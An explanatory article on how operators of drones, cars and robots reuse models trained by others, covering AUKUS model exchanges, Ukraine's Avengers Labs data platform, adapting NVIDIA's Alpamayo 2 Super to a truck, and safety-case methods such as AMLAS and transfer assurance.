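# Sharing Trained Models Between Operators of Autonomous Systems: Transfer, Testing and Inherited Faults

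## What operators share, and why

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car, a drone or a warehouse robot, that acts in the physical world without step-by-step human control. Its operator is the company, agency or armed force that runs it. Some operators train all of their machines' software themselves, but a growing number start with a model that another organisation, the supplier, has already trained, and adapt it to their own machine and the place where it runs. This saves a great deal of work. It also means the operator runs a component it did not make and can only partly inspect.

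### The model and the machine around it

A model is a mathematical function that contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, the weights. In a drone that looks for vehicles, the function takes a camera image as a grid of brightness values, multiplies and adds those values with its weights through many layers, and returns boxes around parts of the image, each with a label and a score. Before training, the weights are more or less random and so are the boxes. Training runs thousands or millions of labelled examples through the function, boils the errors down to one number, the loss *L*, and moves every weight *w* a small step in the direction that makes the loss smaller:

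$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The constant η sets the size of the step. Once the outputs match the labels well enough, the developers usually freeze the weights, and the machine runs on them until somebody trains it again.

Operators who share a model usually share its weights and the code that fits its layers together. The combined effect of all the training examples is spread across the weights, but the weights contain no list of those examples, and no single weight stands for "tank" or "stop sign". In ordinary software, an engineer can find and change the line that makes a car brake when the gap falls below 20 metres. With a model, she can run as many test images as she likes, but she cannot tell from reading the weights that the supplier had no pictures of snow. Much of the difficulty in taking over somebody else's model comes from being unable to read its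 weights in this way.

The trained model is only one part of an autonomous system. Cameras, radar or laser scanners take the measurements, and ordinary software aligns these in time, corrects for the lens and crops the image to the size the model needs. The model then detects objects. In newer designs it also outputs movements, as a vision-language-action model does from camera images and text. Control software converts the planned movement into steering angles or motor currents, a step that depends on the mass, brakes and tyres of the particular machine. There is normally also a fallback, such as an emergency brake that works from radar alone, a drone's routine for flying home when it loses its radio link, or a person who has to approve the next step.

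The same weights can perform worse in a new vehicle. A car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres a second. If the old vehicle took 0.1 seconds to get from camera to brakes and the new one takes 0.3, the car travels six metres further before it starts to slow, and the weights do not compensate for this. The fallback system matters as much. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian, independent radar braking may make the difference between a near miss and a death.

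### Five forms of sharing

Forms of sharing differ mainly in how much the receiving operator can inspect and change. In the most open form, the supplier publishes the weights for others to download and build on, as the chip maker Nvidia does with its driving model Alpamayo 2 Super. In the most closed form, the supplier licenses a finished driving system. The Chinese company Momenta, for example, supplies driver-assistance software to several carmakers, including Toyota and Mercedes-Benz, for cars they sell in China. Under such a licence, the carmaker typically gets a working product and ongoing updates, and the supplier keeps the means of retraining it.

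Robot makers tend to share base models, which are broadly trained models that others adapt to their own machines and tasks. The American start-up Physical Intelligence trained one, π0, on recordings from several kinds of robot and then published the weights, so this form of sharing overlaps with the first. Robots differ in embodiment, meaning their physical form, which includes joints, grippers, cameras and dynamics. The buyer of a new arm therefore usually does some fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data from the new use. Fine-tuning uses the formula above but starts from the supplier's weights instead of random ones. Where the robot's computer is too small for the full model, engineers may use distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate the larger one's outputs. The smaller model has entirely new weights, but it can pick up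 the larger one's mistakes because those were among the outputs it learned to copy.

Allied armed forces exchange models with each other, and Ukraine offers its allies training data instead of a model. Both kinds of sharing have a fairly long public record.

### Models that allies exchange: the AUKUS trials

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021. Its first pillar is nuclear-powered submarines for Australia, and its second covers other technology, including AI. In April 2023 the three countries flew a joint swarm of drones at Upavon in Wiltshire to detect and track military vehicles. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial*, more than 70 military staff, civilians and contractors took part. The drones included the British Blue Bear Ghost and an Australian CT220,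 which Boeing's subsidiary Insitu makes. The trial also used a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior armoured vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle, a hired Abbot self-propelled gun and an OT-90 troop carrier from the former Eastern Bloc, most of them apparently as targets for the drones to detect.

The teams developed detection models together and flew them on different countries' aircraft. When the mission changed and a new kind of target appeared, they retrained the models while the drones were in the air and sent the new versions to the other two countries. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) described both the in-flight retraining and the use of exchanged models on one another's drones as firsts. None of the three governments specified whether the retraining ran aboard the aircraft or on the ground.

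Adding a target in a hurry is a well-known risk because every training step changes weights that the model also uses to recognize older targets. A model that has just learned to recognize the OT-90 can therefore get worse at recognizing the Challenger. A careful team would rerun the old tests after each update and before each upload. The ministry reported that the teams did "apply test and evaluation processes" but gave no results.

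Exchange soon spread beyond small drones. The UK government's *Dstl AI success with AUKUS* (December 2023) reported that British algorithms had processed data aboard US maritime patrol aircraft for the first time, as part of joint work on finding submarines. Dstl, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, had also organised the Upavon trial. In July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Defence, algorithms that Australia, the UK and the US had developed together ran on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft and analysed signals from all three countries' sonobuoys, the floating microphones that aircraft drop to listen for submarines.

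The second drone trial took place during Project Convergence Capstone 4, a multinational exercise led by the US Army. The defence publication Janes dates the trial to February and March 2024. According to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, several drones from each country flew in the same airspace while a joint AI team retrained models and loaded them onto the aircraft. British officials described a system that let a person "locate, disable and destroy" targets on the ground, but the Australian Department of Defence (2024) stated that the strikes were simulated and that the core team working on the models was on the ground. The British officials also reported "significant improvements" since 2023, without giving a figure. They wrote that the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven", so it was presumably still unproven when they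 published this in August 2024.

By the Army Warfighting Experiment on Salisbury Plain in March 2026, exchanging models had become almost routine, at least by officials' accounts. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026), Hing-Wah Kwok of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group described retraining models in the field and swapping them quickly through common standards. Soldiers launched up to six drones at a time, up from two in earlier exercises, and improved the models over repeated rounds of identifying and confirming targets in wet woodland. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) suggests that the countries also pooled training images, which soldiers had to enter themselves, a job one drone pilot called "a mammoth task". Each country's server passed what its swarm collected to the other two. The countries spent two weeks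 preparing and took turns flying missions in the third.

The common standards help systems exchange data, but they don't show that a model works. *Common Knowledge* (Flisi, 2025) describes one of them, the US Army's Integrated Sensor Architecture, which lets one country's systems find and read data from another's sensors. A standard like this can get a shared model the right kind of input, but only a test on both aircraft can show whether the model detects a camouflaged truck as well through an Australian lens as through a British one.

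Such tests may well exist, since the 2026 experiment ended in a series of assessed missions that somebody must have scored. But the official accounts from 2023 to 2026 contain no detection rate, no false alarm rate and no comparison of one model on two countries' drones. Armed forces have an obvious reason to withhold these figures, since a published miss rate would help anyone trying to hide. Still, officials in every round have claimed that the partnership achieves more than any one country could alone. A fairly simple way to test that claim would be to train one model on a single country's images and another on all three countries' images, then fly both over the same targets. If the governments have run this test, they have not published the result.

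### Data in place of a model: Ukraine's Avengers Labs

Ukraine lets others train their own models on its combat footage without handing the footage over. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, opened the scheme to allies on 12 March 2026, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). The platform, now called Avengers Labs, draws mostly on DELTA, the battle-management system into which Ukrainian units feed their drone video. Yuriy Myronenko, a deputy minister, says in Military Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield AI data to allies in world first move* (2026) that the platform's security follows standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and that large consulting firms audit it every year.

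A company that wants to join applies to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence. The ministry checks that the company's owners and managers have no ties to Russia, that the company is under no sanctions and that it does not work in occupied territory, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (August 2026). The company then chooses the kind of target it needs. Ruslan Prylypko of the drone group Aerorozvidka told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that a developer of interceptors for Shahed attack drones needs thousands of examples of Shaheds from different angles and has no use for trenches. Training happens in a "sandbox", an isolated computer system where the company can work with the footage but cannot download it. When a model makes few enough errors there, counting both false detections and misses, the company can load it into a drone's fire-control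 computer, according to *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN that relays a New York Times report.

The footage stays on the platform, and companies take away only the trained weights. This protects Ukraine's soldiers but makes it harder for the companies to trace faults in their models. Suppose a British firm finds in 2027 that its model confuses tractors with artillery. Without a copy of the training images, it would have to go back to the platform to look for the cause, if it still had access.

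The companies get free access but must license any software they develop with the data to the Ukrainian army, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays the same New York Times report. Ukraine therefore supplies data and receives models trained on it. About 30 Ukrainian firms were using the platform by November.

Britain was the first foreign state to sign. On 24 August 2026 Britain and Ukraine published the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, which covers "co-developed models, secure data and compute pathways, and joint assurance". Assurance here presumably means evidence that a system works safely, but the declaration doesn't define it and creates no legal obligations. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that a month later the British defence ministry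 invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, with a particular interest in machines that keep working when an enemy jams communications or satellite navigation. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, that Britain was considering the data for decision support and identifying targets. Denmark got access in November, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Denmark sign strategic AI cooperation documents*.

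Fresh data matters a great deal because Russian crews weld cages and improvised armour onto their vehicles, and a model trained on older pictures may not recognise a modified tank. In March, Military Times described the datasets as updated in almost real time. By September, Livingstone was reporting that Ukraine anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, to protect people who are still fighting. Nobody has said how long the delay is. A week would probably be harmless, but several months might not be, because CEPA reports that designs at the front change in months or sometimes weeks.

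On testing, Ukraine has published a little more than the AUKUS countries, and what it has published is hard to use. The ministry's headline figure is that the detection system it trained on this data finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time, by day and night, across more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. That is a statement about recall, the share of real targets that the model finds:

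$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{targets found}}{\text{targets found} + \text{targets missed}}$$

Calculating recall requires knowing how many targets the model missed, so people must have gone through a sample of the video by hand. The ministry has not given the size of the sample, the conditions it covers, or the model's precision, which is the share of its detections that are real. Finding seventy of a hundred targets is a good result with five false detections but a poor one with five hundred.

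The one public figure on false alarms is weaker still. The head of a company that built a combat model on the platform put the rate of false signals during training at under 5%, according to Fakti.bg. A rate measured during training doesn't show how the model will perform on new footage, and it is unclear what the 5% is a percentage of. If it is 5% of detections, fewer than one alarm in twenty is wrong. If it is 5% of video frames, a camera at 30 frames a second could produce up to 5,400 frames with false alarms in an hour. The figure also covers only one company's model, so it cannot supply what is missing from the ministry's 70% figure.

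How much a model's errors matter depends on whether a person checks its output. Most AI-enabled drones in the war still need a person to confirm the target, and that person can reject a false alarm. The ministry also describes missions in which a drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts on it, with no one to catch the model's errors.

### The case for sharing

The strongest reason to share trained models is that good data is scarce. *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data* (Macaulay, 2026) cites the military analyst Samuel Bendett's estimate that Ukraine had about 2 million hours of battlefield video by late 2024. Labelled data is much rarer. The Avengers Labs set has 5 million annotated frames, which at 30 frames a second is only about 46 hours of video, although the frames come from tens of thousands of flights and so are far more varied than 46 hours of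 continuous filming. People had to label each frame, or at least check the label, and the ministry is probably right that private companies could hardly build a comparable set. Simulation is an alternative, but models that do well in a clean simulation often do badly in the field, and narrowing that gap is one of the platform's purposes.

Operators also share models to save money. The US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* gives three aims for sharing AI and its underlying data: the best available AI, less duplicated effort, and forces that can work together. Sharing surely does save money, since three countries that each label the same tank pay for that work three times, but none of them has published an amount.

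Pooling recordings helps operators train models on rare events, but only to a limited extent. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once in 10 million kilometres of driving, and an operator's fleet drives 1 million kilometres a year. The operator should expect 0.1 encounters a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. If ten such operators pool their recordings, they should expect one encounter a year, and the chance of at least one rises to 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. But a model may need a hundred examples to learn from, and the ten operators together would take about a century to collect them. For the rarest events, operators therefore need simulated or staged scenes as well as pooled recordings. The benefit also depends on the recordings reaching whoever trains the shared model, which contracts and secrecy rules can prevent. In 2024 the US official Kimberly Sablon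 described a broader benefit of sharing within AUKUS, saying the coalition was stronger for no longer training on American operational data alone.

Sharing also reduces the work of repair. When one operator finds that a model misses motorcycles at dusk, the supplier can correct the weights once and send the update to every operator that runs the model, though a bad update would reach them all too.

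### What an operator has to find out

An operator that takes over a model needs to know which claims about it still hold on the new machine. The source system is the machine, place and way of operating that the supplier trained the model for, and the target system is the one it moves to. Each has an operational design domain, the stated conditions (roads, weather, speeds, places) in which it is meant to work. A detection rate measured in one domain is at best a guess at the rate in another. Engineers test the model in two main ways. An open-loop test scores its outputs on recorded data. In a closed-loop test, the outputs affect what happens next, so a small steering error changes what the camera sees afterwards. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The supplier's safety case covers the source system, so the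 operator has to work out how much of it applies to the target system.

An inherited fault is a weakness in a shared model that remains after another operator has adapted it. Most such faults arise by accident from the training data, for example because nobody photographed a type of vehicle in winter. A backdoor is a deliberately planted behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears, such as a sticker on a road sign. Fine-tuning may leave either one in place, because it corrects only the errors that show up in the new data. Where many machines run the same weights, one weakness can produce a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a component or an origin. Car manufacturers already recall whole fleets over a single software fault. A fault in a shared model can also spread from one company to another, and the law has to settle which of them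 reports it and who pays.

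## Deciding what must be tested again

The operator usually has a limited budget for tests, and the supplier's results come from a different machine. To decide what to test, the operator can list the conditions of the source and target systems side by side. Each difference casts doubt on a particular claim about the model, such as that it finds pedestrians at 50 metres or returns a path within a tenth of a second. For each claim in doubt, the operator picks a test that could show it to be false. If the operator decides that a difference does not matter, it writes down why, so that another engineer can challenge the reason later. If the supplier has not stated a condition, the operator should count it as a difference.

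Good performance on a new machine does not show that a transferred model is safe there. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of robots that keep learning in service, distinguishes the transfer of a capability from the transfer of the evidence that it is safe. The survey covers simulations in which Coursey and colleagues found that methods for preserving a robot's old skills during retraining do not reliably preserve its safety. For example, a retrained robot arm could stack cups as well as before but be worse at stopping when a hand gets in the way. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict the results of actions, similarly concludes that safety claims do not carry over unchanged to different contact conditions, time margins, participants or ways of updating the model.

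### What to compare

Sensors usually matter most, because a camera's height and angle affect every image the model receives. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give a sample requirement for a car's object detector: every image in its data must assume a camera position representative of the one on the vehicle. Some geometry shows why. On a flat road, a camera at height *h* sees a point at distance *d* at an angle θ below the horizon, where

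$$\tan\theta = \frac{h}{d}$$

From a car's camera mounted 1.5 metres above the road, the feet of a pedestrian 30 metres away appear about 2.9 degrees below the horizon. From a truck's camera at 3 metres, they appear about 5.7 degrees below it, the same angle as for a pedestrian 15 metres from the car's camera. A model that learned on the car to judge distance from position in the image may therefore estimate half the true distance on the truck. To check for this error, the operator can record drives with the new camera, measure the true distances with a laser scanner, and compare them with the model's estimates.

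Timing must be tested again when the computing hardware changes, because a slower computer delays every output. The supplier's average response time is of little use. Hawkins and colleagues ask that the worst-case time stay within its limit in every driving scenario, and they warn that fetching sensor data over an outside network can slow the model too much. The operator has to measure the worst-case time on the target system's own computer with all its other software running. New hardware can also change the outputs themselves, because engineers often quantize a model for a small computer, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. The operator can measure how much changed by running the old and new versions on the same recorded images and comparing the outputs one by one.

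The machine's dynamics, such as its mass, brakes or joint limits, affect whether it can carry out the movement that the model plans. The operator can command that movement on a track or in a test cell, with the machine loaded and empty, and measure how far the machine strays from it. The operator may be able to skip this test if the model only detects objects. Hawkins and colleagues describe a developer that collects video with an experimental variant of its car and records the assumption that the variant's handling makes no difference to the video. That assumption is sensible for two similar cars, but it might fail for a truck whose cab pitches forward under braking and tilts the camera towards the road.

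Local rules and customs change what counts as a right answer. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a detector that reads a sign correctly but puts it in the wrong place, so that a car on a motorway stops for a sign that applies only to traffic leaving at the junction. Sign layouts differ between countries, so a detector that places signs well in one may do badly in another. This casts doubt on whether the model will behave lawfully and predictably in the new place. Operators could test this cheaply on recorded local scenes in which a local driver has marked the right action, and then run supervised drives.

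Differences in weather and scenery can matter more than an engineer would guess from looking at them. Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, trained an aircraft detector on about 22,000 overhead images of Southern California and ran it on about 10,000 images of Northern California. It was right 93% of the time, against a target of 98%. To find out what was new in the north, they described each image by 12 measures of brightness and colour, split each measure into three bands, and paired each band with the two possible labels, plane or no plane, which gave 72 combinations. Eight of these occurred in the northern images but not in the southern ones, and all eight were for images with planes. Four involved unusually large variation in brightness or colour, and four involved unusually low values, so the detector had not been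 trained on planes in dark pictures.

The team then used a finer version of this count to pick northern images to add to the training set. The detector reached 97% with 157 of these images, compared with 95% with 157 northern images chosen at random. Retraining a single layer on 80% of the northern images brought it to 98%. The finer count doesn't use labels, so an operator could run it first and then pay to label only the images that fill gaps in the training set. These figures are averages, though, and don't show which planes the improved detector still missed.

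Cody and colleagues also tried to predict the drop without labels, using a result from learning theory:

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + d + C$$

The error on the target, ε_T, is at most the sum of the error on the source, ε_S, the distance *d* between the two sets of data, and a term *C* that depends on factors such as the model's complexity. The planes that the detector missed lay 2.4 units further from the southern data than the planes it found. For images without planes, the distances for right and wrong answers differed by only 0.1. A large distance is therefore a reason to test again, but a small distance is a poor reason to skip testing.

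The task may also differ. *Who Improves the Robot?* defines a task by the sequence of skills it needs. Taking a cup from a table and taking one from the top of a cabinet are therefore the same task, but taking one from inside a closed cabinet is a new task because the robot must also open the cabinet. Separate scores for opening and grasping do not show that a robot can do one after the other, so the whole sequence needs a trial. Even when the sequence of skills stays the same, a new camera or control interface can invalidate the safety evidence.

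Finally, how reliable the model must be shown to be depends on the vehicle's fallback. Suppose a model misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and the source car's radar brake catches nine of every ten misses. One pedestrian in 10,000 gets past both. On a target vehicle without the radar, the same model lets one in 1,000 through. The switch to the fallback also needs its own test. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a proposal to extend the car industry's main functional safety standard, treats it as a separate claim that the vehicle must hand over from its main driving function to the fallback in time and without creating new hazards. Under this proposal, a success rate counts as evidence only together with the conditions in which it holds. An operator can cut the model's output at speed on a track and time how long the vehicle takes to reach a safe state.

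### Example: Alpamayo 2 Super on a four-camera truck

NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super in August 2026. The model takes camera images, text and a record of the vehicle's recent motion, and returns a planned path with a written explanation. NVIDIA names truckmakers among the companies that can adapt it. Suppose a truckmaker wants to use it on an articulated truck with four cameras on the cab, hauling freight in Poland at night. The model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), describes what the company has checked. It also states that putting the model into a system requires additional testing with data specific to the use, which NVIDIA leaves to the truckmaker.

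| Point of comparison | What NVIDIA has published | The truck | Claim in doubt | Test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Six cameras in the validated driving profile | Four cameras, about 3 metres up | The model judges distances correctly and notices traffic from behind | Record drives with six cameras and a laser scanner, then compare the model's paths with four and with six |
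| Timing | Four synchronized frames per camera | Cameras that may drift out of step | The model judges other vehicles' speeds correctly | Replay recordings with deliberate timing errors, and log the real errors on the road |
| Dynamics | A 6.4-second path for a vehicle without a trailer | Tractor and loaded trailer | The whole truck stays in its lane and can stop within the planned path | Simulate with a trailer, then run track trials, loaded and empty |
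| Computing hardware | One tested processor, the H100, and peak memory of about 70 GiB with seven cameras | An in-vehicle computer with 64 GB | The model runs in the truck at all | None needed, because the model does not fit |
| Rules and customs | Deployment "Global", with no breakdown of training data by country | Polish roads, truck speed limits, low bridges | The model obeys limits that apply to trucks and not to cars | Recorded local scenes with truck signs, labelled by a truck driver |
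| Weather and scenery | Test scenes that include bad weather, with no separate score for it | Night and winter | Performance holds in the dark and in snow | Separate scores for night and snow on the truck's own routes |
| Task | Driving on roads | Also reversing to a loading bay | The model can reverse a trailer | Trials in a closed yard, or leave reversing to a person |
| Fallback | None in the model card | A driver, or radar braking | The truck stops safely when the model fails | Cut the model's output at speed on a track |

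The truckmaker has to check which four cameras its truck has. The validated driving profile uses two front cameras, one wide and one telephoto, plus cameras facing left, right, rear left and rear right. NVIDIA has also published a simulator configuration for the model with only the front pair and the left and right cameras. This gives the truckmaker some evidence for a truck with those four, although the truck's cameras sit higher, but none for a truck with two front cameras and two rear-facing ones on its mirrors. *LLM Info* (2026), NVIDIA's fact sheet on the Alpamayo family, lists running on varying camera counts as one of the model's capabilities. The software will therefore accept four cameras, but the listing is little evidence of how well the truck would drive with them.

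The 6.4-second planned path may be too short for a truck. At 80 km/h (22.2 metres a second), a truck that brakes at 3 metres per second squared takes 7.4 seconds to stop, so the path would end while the truck was still moving at about 11 km/h. Trucks brake harder than this on dry roads, so the problem would occur mainly on wet or icy ones.

The path's shape is a problem as well. According to the fact sheet, the model plans with a unicycle model, which treats the vehicle as one point with a speed and a heading. A trailer does not follow that point. If the coupling moves steadily round a circle of radius *R*, and the trailer's axles lie a length *L* behind the coupling, the axles move round a smaller circle:

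$$R_{\text{trailer}} = \sqrt{R^2 - L^2}$$

With *R* at 20 metres and *L* at 8 metres, the trailer's axles follow a radius of 18.3 metres, so the trailer cuts the corner by about 1.7 metres. A cyclist waiting at the kerb could be standing in that space.

The hardware row needs no test because a calculation is enough. The model's weights, about 34 billion at two bytes each, take up 68 GB alone, and NVIDIA's intended in-vehicle computer, DRIVE AGX Thor, has 64 GB of memory.

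### What the large model's results show about the small one

NVIDIA calls the large Alpamayo models "cloud-side teacher models" and does not intend them to run in a vehicle. Developers distil a smaller student model from them and quantize it for the vehicle's computer. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027, so an operator has almost no road record to consult.

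The published driving scores are for the teacher. On 1,434 difficult recorded scenes, its path differed from the recorded one by 0.911 metres on average over 6.4 seconds. By convention, this measure uses the best of six paths the model proposes, but a truck can drive only one. In closed-loop simulation on 913 scenes, NVIDIA scored the model at 1.50 ± 0.13, against 1.37 ± 0.10 for the smaller Alpamayo 1.5, so the ranges overlap. NVIDIA notes that the simulation reveals collisions and near misses that recorded scenes cannot. Both results may help a truckmaker choose a teacher, but neither measures how often a student with different weights will hit something.

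Two models can have the same pass rate but fail in different ways. In *SIMFORGE-D1.5*, an outside developer, michaelvu1207, removed parts of Alpamayo 1.5 until it was 35% smaller, trained the result to reproduce the original's behaviour, and ran both models on the same 32 simulated scenes. Both passed 24. The original failed by causing three collisions and leaving the road five times, while the smaller model did each four times. The developer also ran the original on FlashDrive, a faster way of executing it, and this version passed only 20 scenes, with nine road departures. Each system ran only once on the 32 scenes, so chance could explain much of these differences, and an operator would need far larger samples to be sure.

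The teacher's results are most useful for choosing tests. A student tends to inherit its teacher's mistakes, so a list of the teacher's failures is a good first set of test scenes. The teacher's successes are weak evidence about the student, because they show only that it had a good example to copy. NVIDIA also suggests using the large model to grade smaller ones. This would catch places where the student departs from the teacher but not the mistakes they share. *Who Improves the Robot?* raises the same problem for a robot in which one learned model both proposes actions and assesses their safety. Grading should rely on a different source, such as distances from a laser scanner or labels from people.

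### AMLAS: a safety case for one learned component

An operator with all these test results still has to turn them into a safety case. AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for this that a group at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages, which run alongside the model's development:

1. **Scoping.** The developers work out which of the whole system's safety requirements fall to the learned component. One might be that, from 50 metres away, it must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing and place them correctly.
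2. **Requirements.** They turn this into something measurable, such as detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and locating them within 5 pixels, across the range of lighting that the car will meet.
3. **Data.** They collect data for training and for their own tests, while a third set stays hidden from them. They check that all of it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning.** They train candidate models, choose one and log the reasons for their decisions.
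5. **Verification.** People who are independent of the developers try to break the model with the hidden data. They may also use mathematical proof.
6. **Deployment.** The developers put the model on its real hardware, connect it to sensors and controls, test the whole system in realistic scenarios and set up monitoring for the assumptions they have made.

For the data stage, Hawkins and colleagues take a detector for 43 kinds of road sign and consider seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of partial cover, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. They expect developers to find the combinations the data doesn't cover and argue why each gap is acceptable, rather than fill every one. An operator that adds a second camera height doubles the number of combinations to 33,712 and inherits arguments about gaps that somebody else made for a different vehicle.

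The deployment stage can also depend on the source system in ways that are easy to miss. The guidance gives the example of a pedestrian detector that is not reliable enough on single images, so the system takes a majority vote over several frames. Five frames take about half a second at ten frames a second, but one second on a computer that processes only five frames a second. The vote may be just as accurate on the slower computer but come too late.

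The finished safety case is usually a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to show how a claim breaks down into smaller claims and the evidence for each, with the assumptions attached. AMLAS supplies templates with blanks for the details of each system. Paterson and colleagues explain that templates let developers reuse a good structure without reusing a finished argument, which can be dangerous in the wrong setting. The process yields 34 pieces of evidence even for one component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives a complete example for a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians.

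Comparing the source and target shows how far back in AMLAS an operator has to go. The guidance requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for every later update, so that is the minimum, which may be enough for a new computer. A new camera or climate means returning to the data and verification stages. A missing fallback means returning to scoping, because the operator now has to prove more about the model. With a shared model, some of this work may be impossible. NVIDIA keeps Alpamayo 2 Super's training recordings private, so a truckmaker can test how the model behaves near low bridges but cannot find out whether the recordings included them.

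AMLAS also fits Alpamayo badly because it focuses mainly on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and then stays fixed. Paterson and colleagues say they are primarily concerned with traditional components, such as image classifiers, rather than generative models. Alpamayo 2 Super writes text, samples paths at random and was partly trained by trial and error. The examples on the York page, Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, are a satellite wildfire detector, the pedestrian braking system and a sepsis treatment tool, all much narrower than a model that drives a vehicle. A truckmaker could still use the six stages as a checklist, but would have to decide for itself what counts as complete data for a model that also answers questions.

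### Transfer assurance: keeping part of a safety case

Repeating all six stages after every change is expensive. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes redoing only the parts that a change affects. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers freeze most of a network's layers and retrain the rest. The proposed process has three phases.

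In the initial development phase, developers build the model and its safety case with AMLAS. They then identify the assumptions that the safety case depends on and design a monitor for each one. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 0.87, and the safety case assumes that the machine meets a particular type of object once every 10 hours. The classifier would make 0.13 × 0.1 = 0.013 errors an hour, or about one every 77 hours. If the machine starts to meet the object once an hour, there will be an error about every 8 hours, even though the classifier's accuracy hasn't changed. A monitor that counts detections would show the increase in encounters.

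A speech recognizer that learned from adult voices needs a monitor that detects when a child is talking. If a road-sign classifier does worse in fog, a moisture sensor can show when the fog is too thick for the tested accuracy to apply. A farm drone with a six-channel camera can compare its channels. If channel 2 normally agrees with channels 1, 3 and 4 in 98% of cases and that figure falls, the images have probably changed. Some monitors use facts about the world. A pedestrian cannot vanish between two video frames, and a 30 mph sign is unlikely on a British motorway, so a detector that reports one there is probably wrong. Picardi and colleagues also suggest watching for early signs of trouble, such as frequent emergency stops or frequent handovers to the driver.

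The second phase is change analysis, which begins when a monitor raises an alarm or a developer wants to improve the model. People, not software, judge how the change affects the safety case, and they write a report. Sometimes they can leave the model unchanged and restrict when or where the machine operates, such as by keeping it off the road in fog. If they decide to retrain, they plan the retraining and the new safety work together so that one limits the other. In the third phase, redevelopment, the developers retrain part of the model, repeat only the AMLAS activities that the change affects, and update the safety case and the monitors. The machine then returns to service until the next alarm.

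Picardi and colleagues wrote this for retraining within one system, where the same developers hold the original safety case. Extending it to a new operator is not easy. The operator may never have received a safety case, in which case it has nothing to keep. Many things also change at once in a move, whereas the paper's examples mostly involve one change at a time. The monitors may also be wrong for the new place, since a rule about British motorways is of no use in Poland, and an alarm threshold for rare objects depends on how rare they are locally. The most practical approach is probably to treat the move as the alarm, use the comparison of the two systems as the change report, and ask the supplier for its assumptions even if it won't share its data.

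The method also had gaps that Picardi and colleagues acknowledged. Changes in an open environment come in combinations, and it is hard to tell which combination matters. They offered no guidance on whether to gather new data, relabel old data or restrict the machine's use. Most seriously, they had no strategy yet for assuring a model that developers have only partly retrained, which is the case the method is meant for.

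Later work has done more to describe the problem than to solve it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes continuous assurance as a mixture of safety arguments, monitoring, human review, formal proof and recertification. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls for safety cases that link every claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that experience in service can strengthen or overturn the claim, but it lists the evolution of such cases as a topic that still needs research. The closest thing to a working checklist is in the survey *Who Improves the Robot?*. For a move to a new domain, it asks whether the evidence covers the target and whether the robot's actions still mean the same thing there. For new hardware, it adds checks on sensing, actuator limits, control timing and the state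 of the machine at handover. The survey presents these checks as its own synthesis and does not report a trial of them as a set.

### Whether anything carries over

A serious objection to keeping parts of the old safety case is that even a small change in the training data can alter a model in ways nobody can predict, as Picardi and colleagues accept. This is why current practice calls for a complete new assessment after retraining. If this objection is right, an operator cannot rely on any part of the old safety case.

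The objection does not apply when the operator moves a model without retraining it. The same weights give the same output for the same image, apart from small numerical differences between computers. The supplier's results therefore still hold for the supplier's images, but the operator's images may differ from them to an unknown degree. Cody and colleagues' results are encouraging, because a detector that had not been trained on images from Northern California was still right 93% of the time there. They are also a warning, because the loss in accuracy came from a kind of image that no one had thought to check.

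Once the operator retrains, the objection is correct about scores, even if part of the network is frozen. The model is then *f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*)), where *h* is the frozen layers and *g* is the layers that the operator retrains. Retraining does not change *h*(*x*) for any image *x*, so a test of *h* alone remains valid. But every output passes through *g* and could change for any image, including images unrelated to the reason for retraining, so the old accuracy figure no longer applies to any set of images.

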